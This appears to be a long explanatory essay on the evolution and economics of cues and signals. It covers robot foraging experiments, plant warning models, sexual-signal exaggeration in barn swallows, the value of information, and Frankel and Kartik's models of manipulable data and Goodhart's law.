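Robots could keep their lights off at the food without penalty. Yet the index never reached zero, and robots still tended to approach blue light in generation 500. Mitri and colleagues explain this by arguing that the benefit of hiding depends on how rivals behave. When blue light was a good guide to the food, rivals drove towards it, and a robot that lit up while feeding soon had to compete for its place. As more robots kept their lights off at the food, following the light became less useful, and attraction to it fell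 between generations 36 and 200. A robot that lit up at the food then drew fewer rivals and lost less by it, so selection against lighting up weakened. Eventually selection was only strong enough to offset the new mutations that made robots light up again.

The direct evidence for this explanation is rather weak. As expected, selection against lighting up at the food was stronger when robots were more attracted to blue light, but the correlation averaged only 0.13 and was significant in 11 of the 20 populations.

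In a further experiment to test the role of mutation, Mitri and colleagues made mutation and recombination a hundred times rarer from generation 250 onwards. Robots then lit up near the food 8% of the time instead of 12%, which fits the idea that mutation was maintaining some of the light. But the information index did not fall significantly. With fewer harmful mutations the robots foraged better, so they crowded more densely around the food, and this made up for their dimmer lights. They could evolve to control their lights, but they had to gather at the food to feed. If robots are ten times as dense near the food as elsewhere but light up only a third as often there, the area around the food is still more than three times as bright as the rest of the arena.

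Weak selection also left the robots' behavior very varied. In the last ten generations, 61.5% of them never lit up near the food, while 11.2% did so more than half the time, as often as their earliest ancestors. Their responses to blue light varied too, with about a third moving away from it and a little over a third more than twice as attracted to it as the average robot. A rival watching one feeding robot would usually have seen no light, even though the population as a whole still gave away information.

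The robots hid the food because they were competing for it. *The Evolution of Communication in Robot Societies* (Mitri, 2009) reports related experiments with the same kind of robot. When groups consisted of clones and the program selected whole groups by their combined score, robots evolved to light up near the food in 12 of 20 populations and near the poison in the other eight, and the light generally helped their companions in both cases. Robots with lights scored lower than robots without them only when the robots were unrelated and the program selected them individually, and the difference was 4.7%. In tests of five degrees of relatedness within groups, the light became a more reliable guide to the food as relatedness rose (a correlation of 0.59).

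### Plants that compete with their neighbours

The robots lost nothing by turning off a light, but a living thing may lose some fitness by suppressing a cue. *The evolution of signaling and monitoring in plant–fungal networks* (Scott, Kiers and West, 2025) includes this loss in a mathematical model of plants under attack. Many plants share a network of mycorrhizal fungi, which grow into their roots and supply nutrients in exchange for carbon. In laboratory experiments, when caterpillars feed on one tomato plant, others on the same network produce more defensive enzymes. Popular accounts have described trees warning each other in this way.

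Researchers disagree about how much of this happens in nature. *Systemic acquired resistance*, a 2026 review of plant immunity, describes fungal networks as a route for warning neighbours of an attack. *Fungi between threat and promise*, also from 2026, repeats the criticism that a bias towards positive results has outpaced the causal evidence. The model doesn't depend on the outcome of this dispute, because Scott and colleagues asked what selection would do if information travelled at all, whether through fungi or through the air.

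In their model, plants live in patches of $N$. A herbivore attacks one plant first, which reduces that plant's offspring by $d$, and then threatens the others. A neighbour that detects the attack in time can defend itself, which reduces its own offspring by a smaller amount, $s$. Seeds compete for the $N$ places on the patch, and some of the young plants then move to other patches.

An example with invented numbers shows why competition for places matters. Three plants on a patch would each produce 100 seeds in a year without attacks. A plant loses 30 seeds if it is attacked while undefended, 10 if it defends itself, and 5 if it either sends a warning or suppresses a cue.

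| What the attacked plant does | Its own seeds | Seeds of each neighbour | Its share of the patch's seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives off no information | 70 | 70 | 33% |
| Sends a warning signal | 65 | 90 | 27% |
| Leaks a cue | 70 | 90 | 28% |
| Pays to suppress the cue | 65 | 70 | 32% |

The number of places is fixed, so a plant's success depends on its share of the seeds. A warning reduces the share from 33% to 27%, and selection removes it. Suppressing a cue raises the share from 28% to 32%, although the attacked plant ends up with five fewer seeds and the patch as a whole with 45 fewer. In the model, selection favours suppression when

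$$d - s > c$$

where $c$ is the cost of suppression and $d - s$ is what a neighbour loses by not being ready. This condition does not depend on the number of plants in the patch.

Scott and colleagues found that warnings between plants failed to evolve at every migration rate. When few plants migrate, neighbours are close relatives, which favours warning them. But the relatives' seeds also compete for the same places, so a warning that saves one relative's seeds displaces those of another. Scott and colleagues found that these two effects cancel, whether the seeds compete before or after migration.

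Warnings fail when plants compete with the neighbours they would be helping. Where this isn't so, honest warnings can evolve. A plant might be able to direct a warning to its kin, for example, or might benefit itself if better defended neighbours reduced the number of herbivores nearby. Animals escape the problem more easily because relatives can help each other while young and then move away before they compete. Kinship may also matter for some plants. Yamauchi, Takabayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of sensitivity to warning cues from kin in plants*, note that in some species a damaged plant induces more resistance in its kin than in unrelated plants. But this sensitivity can benefit the receiver even if the damaged plant gains nothing, because if herbivores prefer certain genotypes, an attack on a relative predicts an attack on the receiver better than an attack on an unrelated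 plant does.

Scott and colleagues also let plants signal an attack that had not happened. False signals can benefit the sender at first, because neighbours waste resources on defence. Selection then favours neighbours that ignore the signal, so the false signalling doesn't last.

The result for suppression also depends on local competition, and on the assumption that neighbours in the plant model always respond to a cue by defending themselves. In the robot experiment, receivers could evolve to pay less attention, which eased the pressure to hide. Plants in the model can't do this, so the incentive to suppress the cue stays at full strength. The assumption is reasonable as long as the cue is accurate, since a plant that ignored it would suffer the full damage.

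The condition also does not determine how large $c$ is in a real plant. Scott and colleagues suspect that it is often very large because a damaged plant releases so many different chemicals, and that suppressing them all may be impossible. They therefore still consider an unsuppressed cue a good explanation for the tomato experiments.

Field evidence doesn't clearly show that plants hide herbivore attacks from competitors. *Induced resistance to herbivory and the intelligent plant* suggests that selection may favour blends of airborne chemicals that outsiders can't easily use, because informing neighbours can put a plant at a disadvantage. In sagebrush, which it cites as an example, information passes best between close relatives and between plants with similar blends. Damaged goldenrods, by contrast, converge on a similar blend.

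Karban, Rasheed and colleagues (2024), in *Alarm calls of sagebrush converge when herbivory is high*, report that sagebrush populations that suffer more herbivory have less diverse blends. Since sagebrush responds best to blends like its own, more neighbours can probably use the cues where attacks are most common. If competition with neighbours were the main influence on the blends, one might expect the opposite. But several hypotheses could explain the pattern, and plants with similar blends may still release less than they could.

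### Monitoring by a fungus

Another explanation for the tomato experiments is that the fungus detects the attack and signals to the other plants. Scott and colleagues modelled this with a single fungus connected to all the plants on a patch. The fungus does better when its plants are healthy, because they can supply more carbon. Selection favours monitoring and signalling when the fungus gains more from this benefit than it loses by monitoring and signalling. This happens more readily when the fungus has more plants, when attacks do more damage, and when defence takes few resources.

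In the model, fungi never evolve to give false alarms. A plant that defends itself needlessly has less to trade, so the fungus loses by misleading it. The warning stays honest because the fungus benefits when the plants receiving it are well defended, whereas the attacked plant benefits when they are not. Fungal offspring also disperse to random patches in this model, so a fungus that improves conditions on its patch isn't mainly helping its own competitors.

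The result is easier to obtain because the model has only one fungus per patch. Scott and colleagues point out that in a larger network some fungi might leave the signalling to others. The model also allows only the fungus's signalling and the neighbours' responses to evolve, so the attacked plant cannot start hiding its condition from the fungus. Yet its share of the patch falls when its neighbours defend themselves, whether they detected the attack directly or through the fungus. Selection should therefore favour plants that suppress the cues the fungus uses, provided that doing so doesn't reduce their fitness too much. Honest monitoring by the fungus still depends on cues that the plant cannot easily remove.

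### Physical limits on hiding

*Study shows plants are more likely to be 'eavesdroppers' than altruists* (2025), the University of Oxford's announcement of the plant study, compares a cue that plants can't suppress to human blushing. A clearer case is a mouse on a forest floor, which Mitri and colleagues use to illustrate the limits of suppression. The mouse can't cross dry leaves without making some noise. It can avoid calling, but it still has to move and eat, and owls that hunt by ear can locate the rustling and chewing sounds of rodents, according to the review *Evolution and Ecology of Silent Flight in Owls and Other Flying Vertebrates*. The review found no reports of owls locating prey by its calls.

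A mouse can reduce the noise it makes by choosing where to walk. Roche, Schulte-Hostedde and Brooks (1999), in *Route Choice by Deer Mice (Peromyscus maniculatus)*, put male deer mice in an enclosure with conifer litter, hardwood leaves and logs. The mice preferred conifer litter to the noisier hardwood leaves when both were dry. They had no preference when both were wet, which suggests that noise was the reason. They also used logs more where the logs lay on hardwood leaves. Keeping to quieter surfaces restricts a mouse to certain routes, which an owl could in principle learn to watch.

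Predators have a similar problem. In *Landing force reveals new form of motion-induced sound camouflage*, Schalcher, Milliet and colleagues (2024) fitted 163 wild barn owls with motion sensors and analysed more than 80,000 landings. Owls often approach their prey by moving from perch to perch, and a harder landing makes more noise. Their landings on poles became much softer in the last half hour before a strike, while landings on buildings changed only slightly and landings on trees did not change significantly. When an owl attacked from a perch, each extra newton of force in its last landing lowered the odds of success by 15%. The sensors recorded force, not sound, and many other things affected whether a strike succeeded, but the result fits the idea that prey hear the owl land. An owl can land more gently, but it still has to stop its own weight, and females, which are heavier, landed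 with 26% more force than males on average.

Some cues come from processes that an animal can stop only briefly. Small-spotted catsharks develop in egg cases on the seabed, and after about ten weeks the embryos have to draw fresh seawater through slits in the case. The movement and the outgoing water may reveal them to predators. When something disturbs the case, an embryo stops its breathing movements, curls its tail around its body and keeps still, but it cannot do this for as long as a predator might wait. Ripley, De Giorgio and colleagues (2021), in *Ocean warming impairs the predator avoidance behaviour of elasmobranch embryos*, found that this freeze lasted one-seventh as long at 20°C as at 15°C, with five embryos measured at each temperature. Embryos that used more oxygen froze for less time, but oxygen may not be the only limit, because the resting oxygen use of the two groups did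 not differ significantly.

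## How far a trait is exaggerated once receivers respond to it

A feeding gull does better if its rivals notice less, but where females already judge males by tail length, a male does better with a longer tail. Ritualization exaggerates such cues much more in some species than in others. A peacock's train is far longer than flight requires, while many other signals are small and drab.

In *A general model of biological signals, from cues to handicaps*, Biernaskie, Perry and Grafen (2018) argue that how far a trait is exaggerated depends on how strong a cue it was before receivers responded to it. In their model, strong cues change little when they become signals, while weak cues grow a great deal. They describe males signalling to females, but the same mathematics could apply to chicks signalling hunger to their parents or flowers signalling to pollinators.

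### Quality, trait and optimum

Males differ in quality, $q$, which here means how much a female gains by mating with them. Females can't see quality. They see a trait of size $a$, such as tail length, and infer from it that the male has quality $p$. Each male also has a tail length that would suit him best if no female paid any attention to it, for example the length at which he flies best. Biernaskie and colleagues call this the non-informational optimum, $n(q)$, and assume that it rises with quality in a straight line:

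$$n(q) = a_{min} + \beta\,(q - q_{min})$$

Here $q_{min}$ is the lowest quality in the population, and $a_{min}$ is the best tail length for a male of that quality. The slope $\beta$ is how much the best tail length increases per unit of quality. Before tail length affects mating, every male has the best tail length for his quality, and the tail is a cue. A female that uses the right slope can work out a male's quality exactly from his tail length.

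Once females choose by tail length, a male's fitness is

$$w(a,p,q) = e^{\lambda p} \times \exp\left(-\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{a-n(q)}{\sigma}\right)^2\right)$$

The factor $e^{\lambda p}$ is the benefit of seeming high-quality, where $\lambda$ is the strength of female preference. With $\lambda = 1$, each extra unit of inferred quality multiplies a male's fitness by about 2.7. The other factor is the penalty for a tail that is the wrong length for flying. It equals 1 at the optimum and falls on both sides along a bell-shaped curve, faster when $\sigma$ is smaller. With $\sigma = 1$, a tail one unit too long multiplies fitness by 0.61, and a tail two units too long by 0.14.

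A male's true quality enters this formula only through $n(q)$, his best tail length, which is greater for better males. Better males don't gain more from being admired, and a given excess harms them no less.

### The size of the gap

At equilibrium, no male would do better with a different tail and no female would do better with a different way of judging tails. Suppose females infer quality $P(a)$ from a tail of length $a$. If a male lengthens his tail very slightly, the logarithm of his fitness rises by $\lambda P'(a)$ per unit of length because he seems better, and falls by $(a - n(q))/\sigma^2$ because he flies worse. These must balance. Writing $g$ for the gap between the trait and its optimum, and setting $\lambda$ and $\sigma$ to 1, this gives

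$$P'(a) = g$$

Females judge males correctly at equilibrium, so $P'(a)$ is also 1 divided by the rate at which tail length actually rises with quality. Tail length is the optimum plus the gap, so that rate is $\beta + g'$, and therefore

$$g' = \frac{1}{g} - \beta$$

The gap is zero for a male of the lowest quality. Females already rank him last, so he would lose nothing by shortening an exaggerated tail to the length that suits him best. Above him the gap rises very steeply at first, because $1/g$ is huge when $g$ is small. It then levels off as it approaches $1/\beta$, where $g'$ would be zero. Integrating the equation gives the quality at which the gap reaches any particular size:

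$$q - q_{min} = -\frac{g}{\beta} - \frac{\ln(1-\beta g)}{\beta^2}$$

With a slope of 1, the gap reaches 0.9 at a quality of $\ln 10 - 0.9 \approx 1.40$ units above the minimum.

The appendix to the paper reaches the same result from the females' side. With all three parameters equal to 1, its rule for inferring quality is

$$P(a) = q_{min} + (a - a_{min}) - \left(1 - e^{-(a-a_{min})}\right)$$

A female that sees a tail 2.30 units above $a_{min}$ infers a quality of 2.30 − 0.90 = 1.40 units above the minimum. The best tail for such a male is 1.40 units above $a_{min}$, so his own is 0.90 too long, as before. For other parameter values the appendix gives a limit of $\lambda\sigma^2/\beta$. (A figure caption in the paper omits the square. The appendix's formula for signalling costs also lacks a "1 −" before the exponential, and as printed it would give the highest cost to the males that pay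 nothing.)

The table shows what follows for three slopes, with $\lambda = \sigma = 1$.

| Slope, β | Limit of the gap | Quality above the minimum at which the gap is 90% of its limit | Fitness lost to the excess at the limit | Gap for a male one unit above the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 5.6 | 86% | 1.10 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.4 | 39% | 0.84 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 12% | 0.50 |

As the slope approaches zero, the gap for a male of quality $q$ approaches $\sqrt{2(q-q_{min})}$, which is about 1.4 for a male one unit above the minimum. A shallow slope therefore produces extravagant traits only if some males are much better than others. Biernaskie and colleagues write that exaggeration grows without bound as the slope approaches zero, for every male above the minimum, which is true of the limit but not of a male of any given quality.

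### Why weak cues grow more

While females treat the tail as a cue, each extra unit of length raises a male's apparent quality by $1/\beta$ units, which is half a unit if the slope $\beta$ is 2 and two units if it is 0.5. The extra length impairs flight equally in both cases, so exaggeration is four times as rewarding on the shallower slope.

Fitness also hardly changes close to the top of the bell curve, so a small first exaggeration does little harm, while the benefit of seeming better starts immediately. Any male can therefore gain by slightly overshooting his optimum, so an unexaggerated cue can't last in this model once the response benefits senders.

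Exaggeration then protects honesty, as the male 1.40 units above the minimum shows. Suppose the slope is 1 and he keeps the tail length that is best for his flight. A male of the lowest quality could copy him by growing a tail 1.40 units too long. Poorer flight would multiply the copier's fitness by 0.37, but better mating would multiply it by 4.07, leaving him about 50% fitter than if he had been honest. At equilibrium the better male's tail is 2.30 units above $a_{min}$, and copying it would leave the male of the lowest quality with only 29% of the fitness he has when honest. The better male can bear this tail because it is only 0.90 units too long for him. Even with the harm to his flight, he is 2.7 times as fit as the male of the lowest quality.

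If the slope were 2, the better male's best tail would be 2.81 units above $a_{min}$ without any exaggeration. A male of the lowest quality that copied it would keep only 8% of his fitness. Only males of nearly the same quality could still gain by copying him, so a small exaggeration would be enough to deter them.

### Honest, but no longer a cue

At equilibrium, males of each quality have their own tail length, and better males always have longer tails, so females can infer quality as exactly as before. But tails are now longer than flight requires because of how females respond, so tail length is a signal. It stays honest because a given tail length is always further from a worse male's optimum than from a better male's.

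Females need a new rule to judge the exaggerated tails, however. A female that still used the old slope would overestimate the better males by up to $1/\beta^2$, which is a quarter of a unit for a slope of 2 and four units for a slope of 0.5. The model compares equilibria without following the transition between them, so it leaves out any losses that females suffer while their rule is out of date. Once females have adopted the new rule, they are as well informed as before, and the males bear the losses from the change.

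Biernaskie and colleagues conclude that cues and costly signals lie on a continuum. A trait remains a true cue only if senders have nothing to gain by exaggerating it. But if the slope is very steep, or if even small departures from the optimum are very harmful, a signal looks almost exactly like the cue it came from, so the size of a trait is poor evidence of whether senders have shaped it.

The handicap principle, proposed by the biologist Amotz Zahavi in 1975, holds that signals are reliable because they are costly. Penn and Számadó (2019) reject it in *The Handicap Principle*, arguing that selection favours efficiency over waste and that the costs honest senders bear are neither necessary nor sufficient for honesty. The model supports the second claim. On a steep slope, honest males bear almost no cost, and the cost they would bear for cheating keeps them honest. On a completely flat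 slope, all males would have the same optimum, and the cost of each longer tail would exactly cancel its benefit. Males would then bear the highest costs for their tails, yet a poor male would do just as well by copying a good one.

### What the model assumes

Females in the model judge tail length without error, so they can infer every male's quality exactly even from a "weak" cue, where tail length changes only slightly with quality. In nature, females would probably make more mistakes with such a cue, since small errors in judging length would become large errors in judging quality. Biernaskie and colleagues acknowledge that females may then be less likely to evolve a preference, in which case costly signals would be rarer than the model suggests.

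The slope is also fixed. Tails get longer, but the best tail length for flying stays the same for a male of a given quality. This may be wrong over long periods, because the rest of the body can adapt to a long tail, as may have happened in swallows.

In the model, quality has only one dimension, and males of equal quality can lengthen their tails equally easily. A real male might be healthy but a poor father, and tail length alone can't reveal both. The honest equilibrium also breaks down if tails can't exceed a certain length, because several of the best males may reach that maximum and females can't tell them apart.

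### The tails of barn swallows

To test such a model, biologists have to separate the part of a trait that is useful even without receivers from the part that exists for them. They have tried this with barn swallows, whose outer tail feathers end in long, thin streamers. Females prefer males with long tails, but streamers may also help a bird turn tightly. Biologists usually trim the streamers and see how well the bird flies. If the tail is at its best length for flying, any cut should make flight worse. If mate choice has lengthened it further, a small cut should improve flight and a larger one should impair it.

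In *The function and evolution of the tail streamer in hirundines*, Rowe, Evans and Buchanan (2001) trimmed up to 20 mm from the streamers of Scottish barn swallows, released the birds into a maze of hanging strings, and timed 84 of them. The birds flew through fastest when their streamers were about 12 mm shorter than normal (95% confidence interval roughly 10 to 19 mm). Average tail length is about 108 mm in males and 90 mm in females, so most of the tail seems to be useful in flight. The best cut did not differ significantly between the sexes, but a female preference for long-tailed males doesn't directly explain why females' tails should also be longer than is best for flight.

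Bro-Jørgensen, Johnstone and Evans (2007), in *Uninformative Exaggeration of Male Sexual Ornaments in Barn Swallows*, used tail-length experiments to find out which part of the tail differs between males. The best length for flying varied significantly between males, predicted a male's actual tail length, and carried information about how well he flew. The extra length beyond that, again about 12 mm on average, did not vary significantly between males and carried no such information. A female that prefers long tails can therefore learn about a male's flying from the part of the tail that he would have had without her preference.

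Bro-Jørgensen and colleagues present this as evidence against theories in which better males exaggerate more, but it fits the model of Biernaskie and colleagues rather well. In that model the gap is nearly constant except among the worst males, so differences in tail length are almost entirely differences in the optimum. Biernaskie and colleagues suggest that swallow tails had a steep slope to begin with, which makes the gap level off quickly. But the data would look the same if every male grew an extra 12 mm for some unrelated reason. A stronger test would estimate $\beta$, $\lambda$ and $\sigma$ in several species and check whether species with steeper slopes exaggerate less.

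The constant gap also depends on the shape of the cost curve. *Sexual selection and condition-dependence* (2009) shows that exaggeration can increase, decrease or leave unchanged a trait's dependence on its bearer's condition, depending on how costs rise with the trait's size. We therefore can't infer from uninformative exaggeration in swallows whether exaggeration is informative in peacocks.

Biologists also dispute the swallow measurements. Aparicio and Møller used randomly generated data to argue that the 2007 results were artefacts. The original researchers replied in *Tail manipulations affect fitness traits in male barn swallows* (2012) that the effects in those random data were not statistically significant.

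Hasegawa (2024) raises a more fundamental objection in *Compensatory traits can explain the concave cost function of purely sexual traits*. If swallows evolved larger wings to cope with longer tails, a bird with a trimmed tail may fly badly only because its wings no longer match its tail. Hasegawa demonstrated the idea with four balancing toys, each with a drinking straw as a tail and clay on its wings as a counterweight. The toys balanced best when he shortened the straw by an intermediate amount, although the straw had never helped them to balance. By the same reasoning, much more than 12 mm of a swallow's tail could be due to female preference.

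Rowe and colleagues partly answered this by gluing artificial streamers to sand martins, close relatives that have none. The longer the streamers were, the faster the birds flew through the maze. Sand martins can't have adapted to flying with streamers, so this suggests that streamers help in flight from the start. The effect was significant only when the analysis allowed for the date of capture.

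The best length may also depend on what the bird is doing, since streamers that help in a tight turn may only add drag in level flight. Cuervo and de Ayala (2014), in *Effects of experimental tail shortening on the phenotypic condition of barn swallows*, therefore looked at the general condition of 56 Spanish swallows about a month after cutting 1, 11 or 21 mm from their tails. Birds with the 11 mm cut had fewer white blood cells, a sign of better health, but lost weight compared with the others. Cuervo and de Ayala concluded the tails were 7 to 15 mm too long for flight. Their earlier analysis of the same experiment, based on the share of red cells in the blood, had suggested the tails were already close to the best length.

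## What information is worth, and how acting on it makes it less accurate

A female swallow benefits from looking at males' tails only if what she sees changes which male she chooses. The same holds for any receiver, and it gives us a way to measure how much a cue or a signal is worth. The value of information is the gain in expected payoff from deciding after seeing it instead of without it. Suppose a receiver observes $x$, and an action $a$ pays $u(a,\theta)$ when the true state of affairs is $\theta$. The value of observing $x$ is then

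$$V = E\left[\max_a E[u(a,\theta)\mid x]\right] - \max_a E[u(a,\theta)]$$

The first term is the receiver's average payoff when it takes the best action for each observation. The second is its payoff from the best action when it observes nothing.

### An opponent that may be weak or strong

An animal meets an opponent that is equally likely to be weak or strong. Attacking a weak opponent is worth +10, attacking a strong one is worth −10, and walking away is worth 0. If the animal cannot tell which it faces, attacking is worth 0 on average, so it can expect 0 whether it attacks or walks away.

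Now suppose that all opponents, weak or strong, give a threat display to claim that they are strong. The chance that an opponent is weak is still 50% after the display, so the display is worth 0. An unreliable cue can be worth more. Suppose 70% of weak opponents but only 30% of strong ones have an unsteady gait. An unsteady opponent then has a 70% chance of being weak, and attacking it gains the animal 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4 on average. Half of all opponents are unsteady and the animal leaves the others alone, so the cue is worth 2 per encounter. An animal that could always tell the two types apart would gain 10 in half of its encounters, so certainty is worth 5.

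With these payoffs, the value of any yes-or-no feature is five times the difference between how often strong and weak opponents have it. In the earlier example, 80% of strong stags and 5% of weak ones roared frequently, so frequent roaring would be worth 3.75. The feature that 55% of strong males and 45% of weak ones had without any selection for display would be worth 0.5.

The value also depends on the decision. If the animal loses 30 instead of 10 by attacking a strong opponent, attacking an unsteady one has an average payoff of −2, so the animal does best to leave every opponent alone. The gait is as accurate as before, but it is now worth nothing because it never changes what the animal does.

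Weak opponents lose when others attack them, so selection favours those that hide their unsteadiness. If they hide half of it, the share that look unsteady falls from 70% to 35%, and the cue's value falls from 2 to 0.25. The value falls by seven-eighths rather than half because 30% of strong opponents still look unsteady, and the receiver benefits only from the difference in how often the two types look unsteady.

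A receiver that doesn't notice the change can end up worse off than one with no information at all. If weak opponents hide four-fifths of their unsteadiness, only 14% of them look unsteady, and an animal that goes on attacking unsteady opponents loses 0.8 per encounter. An animal that noticed the change could gain 0.8 by attacking the steady ones instead. As long as others don't change their behaviour in response, having information can't make a receiver that interprets it correctly worse off, because the receiver can always ignore it.

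### Jervis on signals and indices

Diplomats face a similar problem because rival governments can say whatever suits them. The political scientist Robert Jervis analysed this problem in his 1970 book *The Logic of Images in International Relations*. According to Snyder's *Robert Jervis* (2000), the book applied Goffman's ideas about self-presentation to Thomas Schelling's work on bargaining and credible threats.

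Jervis distinguished signals from indices. A state sends signals to influence how others see it. Their meaning depends on shared understandings, so a deceitful government can send them as easily as an honest one. An index carries some evidence of its own, because observers believe that it is tied to the state's real capabilities or intentions and that the government can't control it to mislead them.

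Jervis's index differs from the biologists' index, such as the pitch of a frog's call. It need not involve signalling, and many examples are cues. His definition also depends on what the observer believes, whereas the biological definitions depend on how a trait evolved.

The political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo gives an example in *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013). Some policymakers believe that governments start conflicts abroad to distract people from trouble at home. For them, social unrest in a rival state is an index of aggressive intentions, and one the rival is unlikely to fake. Policymakers who don't hold this theory see it as an unreliable guide to the rival's intentions.

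Snyder equates Jervis's signals with what scholars now call "cheap talk" and the indices with "costly signals", though the second match isn't exact. Riots are an index that may be very costly to a government, but the government doesn't incur that cost to convince foreigners of anything. Snyder's own description of indices is broader, since it includes behaviour too integral to a state's make-up to fake.

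An index depends on belief, and Jervis pointed out that states can abuse this by manipulating indices that observers think states cannot control. If a government learns that its rival counts troop trains to judge whether it is preparing for war, it can run empty trains. This is likely to mislead the rival more than a false statement would, because the rival already allows for lies in statements. In the example of the two opponents, a sensible receiver loses nothing from the threat display that everybody gives, while a receiver who wrongly trusts the unsteady gait loses 0.8 per encounter.

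Yarhi-Milo examined which evidence observers trust, using more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports on British assessments of Nazi Germany and American assessments of the Soviet Union under Presidents Carter and Reagan. The results fitted best with the idea that leaders tend to rely on their own theories and on vivid information, such as impressions from personal meetings, while intelligence agencies concentrate on military inventories. Yarhi-Milo did not try to establish whether the observers were right, so the study does not show which indices were accurate. But impressions from meetings seem a poor index, because a leader who meets a rival knows that the rival is judging them.

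### Natural action and gaming ability

The economist Charles Goodhart described a more general version of the problem in 1975, when he wrote that statistical regularities tend to collapse when someone puts pressure on them for control. Goodhart's law is better known in a later wording, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Neither version specifies how much accuracy the measure loses or what its users should do about it.

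In the previous section's model of tail length, exaggerated tails remain perfectly informative even when receivers act on them. But the model assumes that males of equal quality can lengthen their tails equally easily. *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) drops that assumption and lets senders differ in two ways. A sender's natural action is what it would do if nobody judged it by that action, much like the non-informational optimum for a tail. Its gaming ability determines how easily it can go beyond its natural action.

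Two students may get the same test score even though one knows the subject well and hardly prepared, while the other knows less but had an expensive tutor. As more depends on the test, tutoring accounts for more of the differences between scores. Frankel and Kartik found that when stakes are higher or a measure is easier to manipulate, people's actions reveal more about their gaming ability and less about their natural actions.

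Frankel and Kartik (2021), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, ask how a receiver should use such data. One of their examples is a search engine that ranks websites. Let $\eta$ be a site's natural action, here the relevance its text would show if rankings did not depend on the text. Let $\gamma$ be its owner's skill at search engine optimisation, which is the practice of altering a site to raise its ranking. The search engine observes a measure $x$ of the text and gives the site a score

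$$y = \beta x + \beta_0$$

where $\beta$ is the weight it puts on the data. It wants the score to match $\eta$, and its loss is the average of $(y-\eta)^2$. The owner wants a high score, but it is costly to move the text away from its natural state. The owner's payoff is

$$y - \frac{(x-\eta)^2}{2m\gamma}$$

Here $m$ is manipulability, which measures how far owners in general change their text when the ranking depends on it. Raising $x$ by one unit adds $\beta$ to the score, and at the margin it costs $(x-\eta)/(m\gamma)$. The owner goes on until these are equal, so

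$$x = \eta + m\beta\gamma$$

If the search engine ignores the text, $\beta$ is zero and $x$ equals $\eta$, so the text is a cue that reveals relevance perfectly. Once the search engine gives the text any positive weight, $x$ also depends on the owner's gaming ability.

If all site owners were equally able to game the rankings, every site's $x$ would rise by the same amount, and the search engine could subtract it. The owners would have wasted their effort, but the data would be as informative as before. Information is lost only because some owners manipulate more than others and the search engine can't identify them.

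### Lost information and misused information

Frankel and Kartik split the loss into two parts. Let $\hat\eta$ be the best linear estimate of $\eta$ that anyone could make from $x$, given how the senders are behaving. Then

$$E[(y-\eta)^2] = E[(\hat\eta-\eta)^2] + E[(y-\hat\eta)^2]$$

The receiver's error has two parts. Information loss is the error that remains even when the receiver makes the best use of the data. Misallocation loss is the extra error from not making the best use of the data.

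In their main numerical example, natural action and gaming ability are uncorrelated, both have a variance of 1, and manipulability is 1. If the receiver sets $\beta_0$ so that scores are right on average, the error in a site's score is $\beta^2\gamma - (1-\beta)\eta$, with $\eta$ and $\gamma$ measured from their averages. The expected loss is therefore

$$(1-\beta)^2 + \beta^4$$

The first term comes from responding too little to real differences in relevance, and the second comes from responding to gaming. The second term contains the fourth power of the weight because the weight enters twice before the error is squared. A larger weight encourages owners to manipulate their text more, and the search engine then multiplies the manipulated text by that same weight.

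| How the receiver uses the data | Weight β | Lost information | Misused information | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores them | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Trusts them as though nobody manipulated them | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Uses the self-consistent weight | 0.682 | 0.318 | 0 | 0.318 |
| Uses the best weight | 0.590 | 0.258 | 0.031 | 0.289 |

A receiver that trusts the data completely does no better than one that gives every site the same score, even if it studied the data carefully. If it collected the data before rankings depended on them, they matched relevance one for one until the receiver began to act on them.

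Suppose the search engine then gathers new data and corrects its weight. With a weight of 1, half of the variance in $x$ comes from gaming, and the best weight for the new data is 0.5. Owners manipulate less at that weight, so the next correction raises it to 0.8, and later corrections give about 0.61, 0.73 and 0.65. The sequence settles at 0.682, which is the best weight for the data that owners produce in response to it. Frankel and Kartik call this a fixed point.

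On its way there, the search engine tries a weight of 0.61, which gives a loss of 0.291 and is almost ideal. It abandons this weight because a higher one looks better on its latest data. Each correction would be sensible if owners kept behaving as they did, but they change their behavior when the weight changes.

### Why it helps to underuse the data

At the self-consistent weight, the receiver already makes the best use of the data it has, so a slightly lower weight hardly increases the misused information. But it also makes owners manipulate less, which reduces the lost information. Reducing the weight by 0.01 lowers the lost information by 0.0064 and raises the misused information by only 0.0004. Reducing it by 0.05 lowers the lost information by 0.032 and raises the misused information by 0.009. Each further reduction helps less, and at a weight of 0.590 the two effects of a small change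 balance.

For the data produced at a weight of 0.590, the best weight would be 0.742. The receiver therefore has to respond less strongly than the data seem to justify. The receiver in this model knows the relationship exactly, so this is unrelated to the usual statistical reason for shrinking estimates, which is that a small sample may mislead.

Allowing for manipulation cuts the loss in this example from 1.00 to 0.318, and underusing the data removes only another 9% of the remainder. Commitment can matter far more in extreme cases. Frankel and Kartik show that when natural action and gaming ability have an almost perfect negative correlation, and manipulability has a suitable value, the self-consistent weight can be barely better than ignoring the data while the best weight is almost perfect.

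Underusing the data works only if senders believe the receiver will keep doing it. Once owners have set up their sites for a weight of 0.590, the search engine could switch to 0.742 and reduce its loss from 0.289 to 0.258. If owners come to expect this switch, they manipulate more and the loss rises to 0.370. The search engine would then resume correcting its weight and end up at 0.682.

A large search engine may be able to resist the temptation because it sets its own rules and site owners respond to them. A small bank can't do much, because if it puts less weight on credit data than its competitors, borrowers still manage their credit records for the other banks, and it makes worse loans. Frankel and Kartik therefore treat the self-consistent weight as a prediction for competitive markets. They suggest that college admissions may become less accurate as colleges compete more, and that improving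 accuracy would take government intervention or collusion.

Animals that read each other's cues are in much the same position as the banks. If one robot had paid less attention to blue light, that alone would not have made other robots hide the food less, so selection would not have favoured such restraint through any improvement in information.

More users can also make the data less informative for existing users, as Frankel and Kartik showed in *Muddled Information*. Suppose that in the worked example a second receiver, as important to the senders as the first, begins to use the same data. Each sender now gains twice as much from a higher $x$, which has the same effect as doubling manipulability. The self-consistent weight falls from 0.682 to 0.5, and each receiver's loss rises from 0.318 to 0.5. An employer that starts to check credit records could therefore make them less useful to lenders,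 even if it doesn't compete with them.

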